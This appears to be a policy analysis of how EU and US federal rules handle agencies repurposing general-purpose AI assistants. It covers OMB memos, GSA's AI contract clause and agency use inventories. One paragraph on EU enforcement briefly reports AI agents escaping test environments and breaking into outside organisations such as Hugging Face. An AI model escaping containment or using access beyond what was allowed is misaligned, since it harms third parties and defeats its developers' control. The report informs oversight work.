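This wording is broader than the definition of a high-risk system because it depends on what a product can do, which a disclaimer does not change. It covers an assistant that ranks recipients on request, even if the supplier's terms forbid eligibility decisions. But if the disclaimer kept the assistant out of the high-risk class, the assistant cannot have breached the high-risk requirements, so it is unclear what the authorities would check. The provision would have more effect if the Commission's stricter view of disclaimers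 prevailed, because more assistants would then be high-risk from the start.

Article 75 also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model, except in some areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. Many chat assistants fit that description. But this exclusive power covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If the benefits agency uses a model maker's own assistant, the AI Office therefore supervises the seller, while the national authority supervises the agency.

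The article gives national authorities and the AI Office ways to cooperate. A national authority that suspects the seller can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. An authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can obtain it through the AI Office within 30 days. Requests to act pass through each country's single point of contact. The deadline for notifying the Commission of these contacts was August 2025, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

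### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand information, test models, order makers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be a poor remedy for one agency's new use, since it would also take the model away from every office that uses it only to draft letters.

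Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked makers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. By 1 September the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

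The most serious cases so far arose from accidents in the makers' own testing. Over the summer, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, escaped test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research.

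Neither case involves a customer's new use. The AI Office has come closest in its requests, whose subjects Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described as including "monitoring how models are used". Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports. If the regulator learned of a break-in at a well-known company that way, it is unlikely to learn of a less visible problem, such as a caseworker's ranking, at all.

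The AI Office also has limited capacity, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It has no say over how an army uses a model, because the Act exempts military uses. The Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, has acknowledged this limit, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

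### Whether model duties can fill the gaps

The best argument for relying on model duties is that they take effect before anyone has named a use. A statutory list of uses does not cover harms that its drafters missed, and it protects few people if an agency never realises that its use is listed. A refusal trained into the model works in every office, including those unknown to regulators. This is a good argument where the request itself reveals the danger. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so the maker can withhold them without knowing anything about the customer.

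Requests to rank people are different because their wording may not reveal their purpose. A benefits office might ask an assistant to sort a list of names by how likely it is that each person's circumstances have changed, in order to decide whom to investigate. A charity might send the same request with the same kind of list to decide whom to help. Only the first is plausibly a listed high-risk use, but a maker judging from the text alone would have to block both or allow both. Makers are right to object that they cannot see a deployer's purpose in cases like this. Their objection is even stronger when an agency or an integrator, a company that builds the model into its own platform, runs the model on servers the maker cannot access.

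The objection is weaker for a maker that hosts the assistant itself. It knows from the contract that its customer is a benefits office, and it could notice case files arriving if the contract let it look. Together those facts would justify asking the agency what it was doing, but the Act gives the maker no reason to ask. Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The Act's definition of these includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking might qualify, but the duty would arise only once the harm had happened and the maker had found out. Before then, a maker that spotted the ranking could suspend the account under its usage policy, but the model rules would not oblige it to tell the national authority or the people on the list.

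## US civilian agencies: impact designations and purchase terms

In the EU, whether an office assistant is high-risk depends largely on what the supplier wrote before the sale. Under the US rules for civilian agencies, a use is "high-impact" if the AI's output carries enough weight in an agency decision with serious enough effects, however the supplier described the product. In principle, this test can cover uses of a general-purpose model that nobody had in mind at purchase. But the agency applies the test to itself and doesn't need outside approval for the result.

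The test comes from one of two memos that OMB issued on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Neither applies to national security systems. In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other agencies buy through, added a standard clause for products that use large language models.

### The role of the output

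OMB Director Vought's (2025) M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to such things as education, housing, credit and jobs; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets, including classified information.

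An agency can therefore use AI in a sensitive process without the use being high-impact. A footnote to the memo makes this explicit. If a caseworker decides a claim and then has the assistant correct the spelling in the decision letter, the assistant contributes nothing to the decision. However, a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

M-25-21 does not explain how much weight makes a basis "principal", though "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have several. The purchasing memo restates the definition with "the primary basis", which allows only one. It also defers to the meaning in M-25-21, so the broader wording should prevail. However, a buyer who read only the purchasing memo would probably designate fewer uses.

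Because the test concerns reliance, a use can become high-impact even if staff keep asking the software to do the same thing. A caseworker might at first read both a case file and the assistant's summary of it, then months later, with a longer queue, read only the summary. The summary would then be a principal basis for her decisions, although nobody had decided that it should be.

### The presumed categories and who can rebut them

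The memo lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Several involve physical danger, such as controlling vehicles or handling hazardous chemicals. Others cover medical diagnosis, crime forecasting and the identification of suspects, risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry, restrictions on protected speech, and decisions about hiring, paying or dismissing federal employees. A use outside the list is still high-impact if it meets the memo's definition.

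The category that matters most to a benefits agency covers applications for critical services and benefits, decisions on continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. Another covers translation where the result is legally binding or directly informs an agency decision. The European Commission's draft guidelines exempt the translation of applications from high-risk status, so the same request to the same assistant could be subject to safeguards in the United States but not in the EU.

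The presumption is awkwardly worded. The list's introduction covers AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is half of what the agency is supposed to presume. An official could argue that a use whose output merely informs a decision is not on the list and needs no paperwork. But the memo's instructions on making determinations treat any use in a listed category as presumed high-impact and require an official who disagrees to explain in writing why it does not meet the definition. This second reading is more sensible, since officials would most likely disagree because the output is not a principal basis.

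"An appropriate agency official" can rebut the presumption. The memo does not specify a rank, and the official only has to notify the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official every agency must appoint to oversee its AI. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the finding at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as law and policy allow, so outsiders may learn of a rebuttal after the agency has made it, but not before.

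The official may not be impartial, because the memo encourages agencies to assign responsibility for accepting risk to people who are accountable for the results the AI is supposed to deliver. In the benefits agency, that could be the manager who wants the backlog cleared.

### Applying the test to the benefits ranking

Suppose the benefits agency is federal, and the team asks the assistant to rank recipients by how doubtful their eligibility looks, then opens reviews from the top of the list. The agency might argue that the ranking is not a principal basis for the final decision, because a person reads each file and decides whether payments continue.

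This defence does not address an earlier decision, the choice of whom to review. Opening a review is also an agency action, and it is based almost entirely on the ranking. Whether opening a review has a significant effect on someone's access to support depends on what the review involves. If recipients must find old documents within two weeks or lose their payments, the effect is hard to deny. If the agency checks its own records and the recipient never hears about it, the agency has a decent argument that the effect is not significant.

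The presumption favours designation in either case, because the list names both continued eligibility and fraud detection. An agency that ranked people to find suspected fraud would clearly fall within the category, while one that used the ranking to schedule routine checks would find the presumption a little easier to rebut.

The agency should make the designation when the team decides to act on the ranking, before it opens the first review. M-25-21 supports this timing because the presumption covers "expected use" as well as actual use, and the agency must complete its testing and impact assessment before deployment. Software built for one job has a deployment date in a project plan, but a caseworker might ask the assistant for the ranking out of curiosity on a Friday and work from the list on Monday. The designation should then be made before Monday, and only the team would know that the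 use had changed.

The memo comes close to a rule on repurposing. It defines a "significant modification" to include a significant change in the "context, scope, or intended purpose" of use. But it uses the term in its rules on reassessing a use that already has an impact assessment, and the letter-drafting assistant never had one. The duty to monitor for changes in the context of use also applies only to high-impact AI. The memo's closing pages, which the policy database AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) reproduces, list AI "being inappropriately repurposed" as a source of risk but impose no related duty.

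The memo's recommendation that agencies write a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, is more useful for this purpose. Agencies had 270 days to do so, until the end of December 2025. Such a policy could explicitly bar the caseworker from ranking recipients without asking first. The memo uses "should" for this recommendation but "must" for most of the duties around it.

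### What a high-impact use requires

An agency must apply seven minimum practices to each high-impact use:

- test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
- complete an impact assessment, and update it periodically;
- monitor performance and harmful effects, with periodic human review;
- train the people who operate the AI to interpret its output;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
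- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public comment on the use, where appropriate.

The memo allows an agency without access to the supplier's model itself to test it by sending requests to the service and studying the answers. The benefits agency could give the assistant old files with known outcomes and check whether it ranked the right people highly, and whether it ranked some groups too highly. Testing this way costs nothing extra, but someone has to assemble the files.

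The impact assessment must cover the AI's intended purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the AI must examine it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, so the duties are already in force, whereas the EU's rules for listed high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027. An agency that does not comply must safely discontinue "the AI functionality". Because M-25-21 applies to functions rather than whole systems, the benefits agency could stop using the model for ranking and keep using it to write letters. Recipients could not rely on the memo in court to force the agency to stop, because the memo states that it creates no rights for the public, so they would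 have to show a breach of some other law.

### Pilots and waivers

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified it. The agency must keep a central record of certifications, let people opt in or out when possible, and still apply the practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. A six-month trial of the ranking in one regional office could presumably qualify, although people in that region would get real review letters. An opt-out would be hard to offer, since the recipients with the most reason to opt out would be the ones the agency most wants to check.

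A waiver exempts a particular application from one or more required practices. To grant one, the Chief AI Officer must find in writing, after a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that complying would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is looser, since an agency under pressure can describe many delays as unacceptable. The Chief AI Officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

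Each of these ways around the safeguards leaves a record. A rebuttal requires a written explanation, a pilot requires a certificate, and a waiver requires a senior official's personal decision. An agency that fails to notice that the ranking is a new use does not have to do any of this. An agency that wanted to avoid the safeguards would find this the easiest way, and other agencies could avoid them the same way by accident.

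### What changed from the 2024 memo

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and merged its two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one. The White House (2025) said the merged category covers uses that need "heightened due diligence", and promised that accountability for AI would follow existing processes for government technology without new layers of approval. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes M-25-21 as more flexible and agency-driven.

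For an unnoticed use, the most important loss is notice to the people affected. M-24-10 expected agencies to tell people when rights-impacting AI had led to an adverse decision about them. The 2025 minimum practices keep appeals but omit this notice. A recipient who doesn't know that software was involved can still appeal, but she is unlikely to ask how the ranking worked, so the agency loses one of the few ways a complaint could reveal the new use.

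### What buyers must foresee

Under M-25-22, officials must try to foresee high-impact uses before they award a contract and, where practicable, warn bidders of them. A team from across the agency should help, and OMB suggests including specialists in purchasing, privacy, civil rights and security. Before choosing a supplier, officials should check for risks that the first review missed.

If an agency foresees a high-impact use, it must tell bidders what documentation it will need, for example enough information to complete an impact assessment. Some bidders may charge more or drop out over a use that might never begin. The purchase is simpler if the official lists only letters, but a year later, when the agency needs information for a ranking assessment, no contract term obliges the supplier to provide it.

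The testing terms also work best for a use that the agency has already named. Officials must test products before award as far as practicable. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data that it has defined, that resembles the data in actual use, and that the supplier ideally cannot see. For the benefits agency, this would mean sample letters, and even a perfect score on those would not show how well the product handles ranking.

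The agency must secure rights to regular monitoring after award, and OMB encourages terms that require suppliers to correct unacceptable behaviour and restore an earlier version if a new one performs badly. Before a supplier releases a new feature, the agency should make sure that M-25-21's requirements will be met. All these terms address changes in the product. An agency that knew about the ranking could use its monitoring rights to test it, but M-25-22 does not require anyone to look at what staff are asking the assistant to do.

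The memo may not apply to the assistant, because it excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. Officials must consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A stand-alone chat assistant is clearly covered, but one added to the agency's office software might not be. M-25-21 would still cover the ranking, because it applies to AI that agencies use as well as AI that they buy, but the agency would not have had a purchase process in which to consider that use.

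M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts only when the agency renews or extends them. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers struggle to tell when in a purchase they should assess risks and impacts. For a general-purpose assistant, one assessment at purchase may not be enough.

### The rules for general-purpose AI that disappeared

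OMB's September 2024 purchasing memo, M-24-18, addressed this problem directly before M-25-22 replaced it. The generative AI section of that memo, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), which AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* reproduces, set extra rules for "general use enterprise-wide generative AI". The term covered widely applicable systems that an agency bought for more than one of its offices, or through a shared contract, for purposes too general to define beforehand. It included assistants that a supplier added to an existing contract, such as one for cloud computing.

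For these purchases, agencies had to consider, but did not have to include, contract terms requiring suppliers to protect against uses contrary to law and policy. The memo's examples were tools for monitoring how staff used the system, guidance on monitoring it well, and technical safeguards such as refusing requests for prohibited outputs. The memo was right to focus monitoring on what staff did with the product.

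M-24-18 also covered repurposing. If an agency bought AI for a use that did not affect rights or safety and later used it, or planned to use it, for one that did, the agency had to update the contract as needed to meet the safeguards. Agencies that bought AI without knowing its future uses were supposed to decide at the planning stage whether the contract should support uses that affected rights or safety. The benefits agency could have bought its assistant for letters and reserved the right to the supplier's help with such uses.

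M-25-22 has no counterpart to the section on general-use AI or the rule on updating contracts. It keeps some related ideas, including notice of new features, and its requirement to warn bidders of likely high-impact uses partly overlaps with the planning rule. OMB also promised separate playbooks for particular types of AI, including generative AI. Agencies may still ask suppliers for monitoring tools or built-in refusals, but OMB no longer tells them in any memo to consider these when buying a general-purpose assistant.

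The old rules hardly applied, so there is no basis for saying they failed. M-24-18 covered most AI contracts only if the agency issued the solicitation on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memo. OMB rescinded the memo eleven days after that date. Its provisions on rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, including the rule on updating contracts, had applied since December 2024, but that was still only about four months. M-25-22 did not apply to new solicitations until the end of September, so those issued in between seem to have fallen under neither memo.

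### GSA's March draft: any lawful purpose

A contract clause could fill some of this gap, because it binds the supplier as well as the agency. On 6 March 2026, GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001, for contracts that agencies across government use to buy commercial products. OMB's M-24-18 had asked agencies to consider having suppliers refuse some requests, but GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) told suppliers not to.

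The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", wording close to that in some defence contracts. The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals learned in training could stay, but it apparently barred separate filters that enforced the supplier's own rules.

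Under the draft, the benefits agency's supplier would have breached the contract by using a filter to enforce a usage policy against eligibility decisions. Only the law would still have limited the agency's use. It is doubtful whether a ranking without M-25-21's safeguards would count as unlawful for this purpose, since the memo is an instruction to agencies and not a statute. The draft would thus have removed the supplier's check on repurposing and left the agency to check its own use.

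Other terms would have helped an agency find the new use. The draft would have required suppliers to provide tools for keeping detailed records of how the system processed government data, and documentation for the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires. It also limited when the supplier's employees could read that data, which made the agency's records more important.

The clause overrode conflicting terms set by the contractor or by a "service provider", such as a company whose model the contractor's product runs on, and made the contractor responsible for the provider's compliance. The law firm Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company uses its AI provider's model under a standard online agreement that it cannot negotiate. If that agreement forbade some government uses,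 the company could not comply with both the agreement and the clause.

The final paragraph of GSA's draft allowed an agency and a contractor to revise the licence, including the bar on refusals, for a particular order. But each contractor would have had to persuade each agency to agree, and they could not have revised the paragraph that gave the clause precedence.

Some objections were about scope. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell commercial products to the government, pointed out that the draft covered contractors who merely used AI in their work, even incidentally. It wanted the clause to apply only where the contractor sold AI as a priced product. The law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that the draft did not refer to suppliers' standard commercial terms. GSA moved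 the comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April and left the clause out of its next contract update.

### The June draft: the scope of the order

GSA's second draft, published on 17 June, dropped the lawful-purpose licence and the bar on refusals. The law firm Jenner & Block had counted both terms among the most significant practical concerns for contractors whose AI platforms have built-in safeguards. According to the firm's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the revised licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and the commercially available features needed to fulfil it.

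This version would make repurposing a question of contract scope, so the outcome would again depend on wording chosen before the new use existed. If the benefits agency's order covered only letter-drafting, the ranking would fall outside the licence, whether or not the law allowed it. The supplier could object if it found out. But an agency that buys an assistant without knowing how it will be used has good reason to describe the scope broadly, perhaps as "administrative support", and a broad enough description would also license the ranking.

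The purchase terms limit the agency to commercially available features. If the supplier's technical safeguards prevent the ordinary commercial product from making eligibility decisions, the agency presumably has no right to a special version that makes them. The safeguards would then remain in place even if the order was broad.

The June draft also softened terms that had little to do with use. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a preference for American AI in place of a ban on foreign components, protection for trade secrets, and a chance for contractors to correct a breach before termination. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted a phased timetable and objected that the duties on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were unworkable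 (PSC, 2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with remaining complaints. Their main concerns included open-source AI and a requirement for "unbiased" answers.

### The final clause

The final text took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that remains policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the final text included changes industry groups had requested.

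The June position on use rights and refusals appears to stand. Will (2026) describes the changes since June in some detail in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and they include neither a return of the lawful-purpose licence nor a new bar on refusals. The clause does take precedence over conflicting supplier policies, terms of service and click-through agreements, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

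Precedence matters only where there is a conflict. A usage policy against eligibility decisions does not obviously conflict with a clause that mainly protects data. If the order's scope were broad enough to include the ranking, the agency could argue that its licence overrides the policy. The supplier could answer that the licence covers only the product as sold commercially, with its refusals intact. Under the June wording, the supplier has the stronger argument if a technical safeguard blocks the request. Its argument is weaker if the product would produce the ranking and only the usage policy forbids it.

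Earlier drafts let the government suspend use until the supplier had fixed performance problems. The final text lets it suspend use "at any time", which helps an agency that discovers an unapproved use. The earlier wording would have fit such cases poorly, because an assistant that ranks recipients fluently might have no performance problem.

The supplier must also tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or degrades performance. Such a notice could alert the benefits agency if its assistant stopped refusing eligibility questions after an update. A caseworker's new request doesn't change the product, so the supplier doesn't have to report it.

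The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents and document tools in which a language model is a material feature, if they handle government data. It could therefore apply to an assistant inside ordinary office software that M-25-22 excludes. It does not apply when contractors use AI only in their own internal systems, which addresses much of the coalition's objection about scope. The clause mostly drops the requirement for "unbiased" AI and instead requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately.

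A GSA spokesperson said the changes would reduce duplicated compliance work and make the clause more workable commercially. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that some of those who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but do not have to, so whether it covers assistants that agencies already have depends largely on individual officers.

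## What agency use inventories record and miss

A designation, a waiver or a contract term can affect the benefits ranking only once someone outside the team knows about it. The obvious place to look is the use-case inventory, the list of AI uses that US civilian agencies must publish every year. An executive order created the inventory in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. Auditors, journalists and benefit recipients can learn about a use from the inventory, although listing a use does not stop it.

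### How a use gets onto the list

For the 2025 inventories, OMB instructed every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence services to submit its AI uses by 22 December and to post a public version on its website by 28 January 2026. Agencies must list uses that are planned, on trial, in operation or recently retired, whether they built the AI or bought it. They may leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. If they are unsure whether to list a use, they should include it.

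Agencies list each use in one row of a spreadsheet. They enter the use's name and stage, the problem it should solve, its outputs, the supplier and the start date, and say whether it involves personal information and whether it is high-impact. For a high-impact use already in operation, they answer nine more questions on topics such as testing, independent review and appeals. Most of these are multiple choice, so a reader can learn that an impact assessment exists but not what it found. The spreadsheet has no field for whether staff have started using an existing system for something new.

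OMB checks the submissions against the required fields, so it can catch a blank field but not a use the agency left out. Closer checks come later and cover only some agencies. In a December 2023 audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates agencies for Congress, recommended that 15 of them correct their inventories. When it reviewed nine of those agencies again in 2025, none had fully done so. Inspectors general, the watchdogs within each department, also examine AI records. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) describes an audit that found the IRS inconsistently tracked data-quality checks on its high-impact models.

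### Bulk certification

OMB considers it impractical to list every use of off-the-shelf AI separately, so agencies may certify 20 common uses in bulk, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports, generating code and searching agency information. These certifications contain very little information. *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), the form completed by OSHRC, a small workplace-safety tribunal, has columns for whether the agency has the use, which product it uses and roughly how many people use it. For image editing, the tribunal reported that it uses Microsoft 365 apps and has 1 to 100 users.

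Agencies must still list any use that they have determined to be high-impact. But summarising is among the 20 common uses, so an agency can certify the use by the caseworker who came to read only the assistant's summaries along with everyone else's. That use needs a separate row only if an official has already found that the summaries are a principal basis for decisions. Because a listing depends on that finding, the inventory will rarely show whether the agency overlooked a high-impact use of its assistant.

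The closest of the 20 uses to the ranking are sorting emails and help-desk tickets, and neither covers sorting people by how doubtful their eligibility looks. So once someone recognises the ranking as a use case, the agency should give it a row, even if it decides that the use is not high-impact.

| Use of the chat assistant | Entry | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Bulk certification | Product and approximate number of users |
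| Summarising case files, no high-impact finding | Bulk certification | The same |
| Summarising case files, found high-impact | Its own row | Purpose and outputs, plus safeguards once in operation |
| Ranking recipients, found not high-impact | Its own row | Purpose and outputs |
| Ranking recipients, not recognised as a use | None | Nothing about the ranking |

### The 2025 numbers

The consolidated inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calculates an increase of 105% over the previous year, while *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, gives 69%. The percentages differ because Government Executive used an earlier total for 2024. Late submissions raised the 2024 list from about 1,700 uses to 2,133, FedScoop reported.

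Some of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to reporting changes, including the addition of research projects the agency had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Other agencies together still added about 1,000 uses.

Agencies designated 445 uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. In 2024, they designated 351, or 16.5%, under the older "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" labels. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of the 445. The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest list, with 447 uses, but very few are high-impact. NASA has one high-impact use. Agencies have different missions, and much of NASA's list is research, but it is harder to explain why a health department has almost no high-impact uses. Agencies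 determined that another 110 uses were not high-impact, though they had been presumed to be.

The counts continued to change after the January deadline. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 174 high-impact uses at the VA in February, 41 fewer than in the consolidated list. Several agencies revised their inventories around the 3 April deadline for safeguards, and some removed high-impact labels.

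Waivers are harder to count because the inventory has no column for them. Each agency posts its waiver summaries on its own website, so an outsider has to visit every site to get a total. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, a web page of the VA's inspector general, states that the office had no high-impact determinations or waivers as of November 2025.

### How consistently agencies apply the label

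Brookings compared the inventories from 2023 to 2025 and interviewed 11 current and former federal employees at eight agencies. To see how the new high-impact test changed agencies' labels, it matched more than 1,000 entries from 2024 and 2025 by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of those 32, the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses were labeled high-impact in 2025 after not being flagged in 2024. Matching by name misses any use that an agency renamed, so these counts probably understate how much changed.

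Brookings also found that more than 85% of high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. It counted answers of "in process" as missing, which seems fair, since testing and assessment are due before deployment. Some of those gaps may have closed since the April deadline.

One Justice Department office listed PATTERN, a well-known tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, while another listed what appears to be the same tool as not high-impact. If offices in one department disagree about software with a single documented purpose, they are unlikely to agree about thousands of differently worded requests to a chat assistant.

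Agencies now have official encouragement to designate fewer AI uses as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the output provides the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that an AI recommendation about a candidate will "pretty logically" weigh heavily on the decision.

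OPM's argument holds if the review is independent, but an inventory cannot show whether it is. The caseworker who stopped reading the files would still appear on paper to be reviewing them. Friedler told FedScoop that asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process would be a much easier test to apply. That test would also bring many more uses under the safeguards, including some where the AI has little effect on the decision.

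### Counting entries for generative AI

GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) examined the inventories of 11 agencies. The generative AI uses listed rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while total AI uses roughly doubled, from 571 to 1,110. GAO identified the generative uses by reading names and summaries and asking the agencies to confirm the results. The VA did not reply in time, so its figure is GAO's estimate. GAO found duplicate entries and empty fields but judged the data good enough for a general overview.

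About 61% of the generative uses supported internal work such as writing and finding information. That figure counts inventory entries and doesn't measure how people use the tools. A narrow tool for ten analysts and a chat assistant for a whole department can each be one entry. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. An entry that describes such a chatbot as a writing aid may be accurate when an official writes it but badly incomplete by the end of the month because employees have started using the chatbot for other tasks.

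### How agencies describe a chat assistant

GSA has a more elaborate system than most. Whitman (2025), in *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, sorts GSA's AI uses into three tiers:

- Tier 1 covers USAi, a chatbot open to every GSA employee, for tasks such as drafting and summarising.
- Tier 2 covers programs that call a language model through a software connection, for example to generate procurement documents.
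- Tier 3 covers AI embedded in existing products, and includes GSA's face-matching software for public logins, a high-impact use.

GSA's tiers mainly reflect how deeply it has built the AI into its work. It treats Tier 1 as the low-risk starting point and places its high-impact example in Tier 3. But an employee could use the Tier 1 chatbot to compare bidders for a contract without any technical integration, and nothing about the software would move that use to another tier.

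GSA has ways to notice when its use of AI changes. Every use must go into a central inventory, a safety team reviews requests for new ones, and systems in production must register again each year. USAi also records user activity and model consumption in real time. The plan describes these records as a way to track costs and detect technical problems, so they might show that an office has doubled its use of the chatbot but not why.

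Other agencies vary in how much detail they record. The Energy Department posts a separate list of common uses with estimated licence counts (*DOE AI Use Case Inventory*). The Government Publishing Office's *Business Unit AI Use Case Matrix* (2026) goes further and breaks chat use down by task, with separate lines for job analysis, writing vacancy announcements and documenting interviews. Someone reading that list could at least ask whether the interview notes influence who gets hired.

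An inventory can also reveal a sensitive use of a general-purpose tool. FedScoop reported that the civil rights office at Health and Human Services disclosed a pilot of ChatGPT in its investigations, where staff used it to explain legal concepts and find patterns in court rulings. The office did not explain in its entry how the tool would ease the staff shortage it was meant to address.

### Consequential uses the inventory did not reveal

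The best-documented case of repurposing is at the VA, which also reports nearly half of all high-impact uses. VA staff are allowed to use two general-purpose chatbots with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) found that clinicians were using them for medical documentation, although the VA had not designated either tool as high-impact.

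The inspectors could not measure how common this clinical use was, but they found 135 prompts that staff had shared on an internal app. Of these, 56 were for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarising patient care and 6 for other clinical purposes, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026). The prompts are good evidence that clinical use occurred but a poor guide to how often, because they show only what staff thought worth passing on.

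The VA had designated another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact. It listens to appointments and drafts notes, and clinicians were using the chatbots for much the same job. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed individual users' responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds sources, while these tools write new text. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the VA did not centrally evaluate prompts or the answers they produced.

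The inspector general criticised the missing high-impact designation rather than the inventory, but that designation determines what the inventory must contain. First drafts and summaries are on OMB's list of common uses, so without the designation the VA could certify the note-writing in bulk. FedScoop reported that the review ran from October 2025 to February 2026, so clinicians were sharing these prompts at about the time the VA was compiling its inventory.

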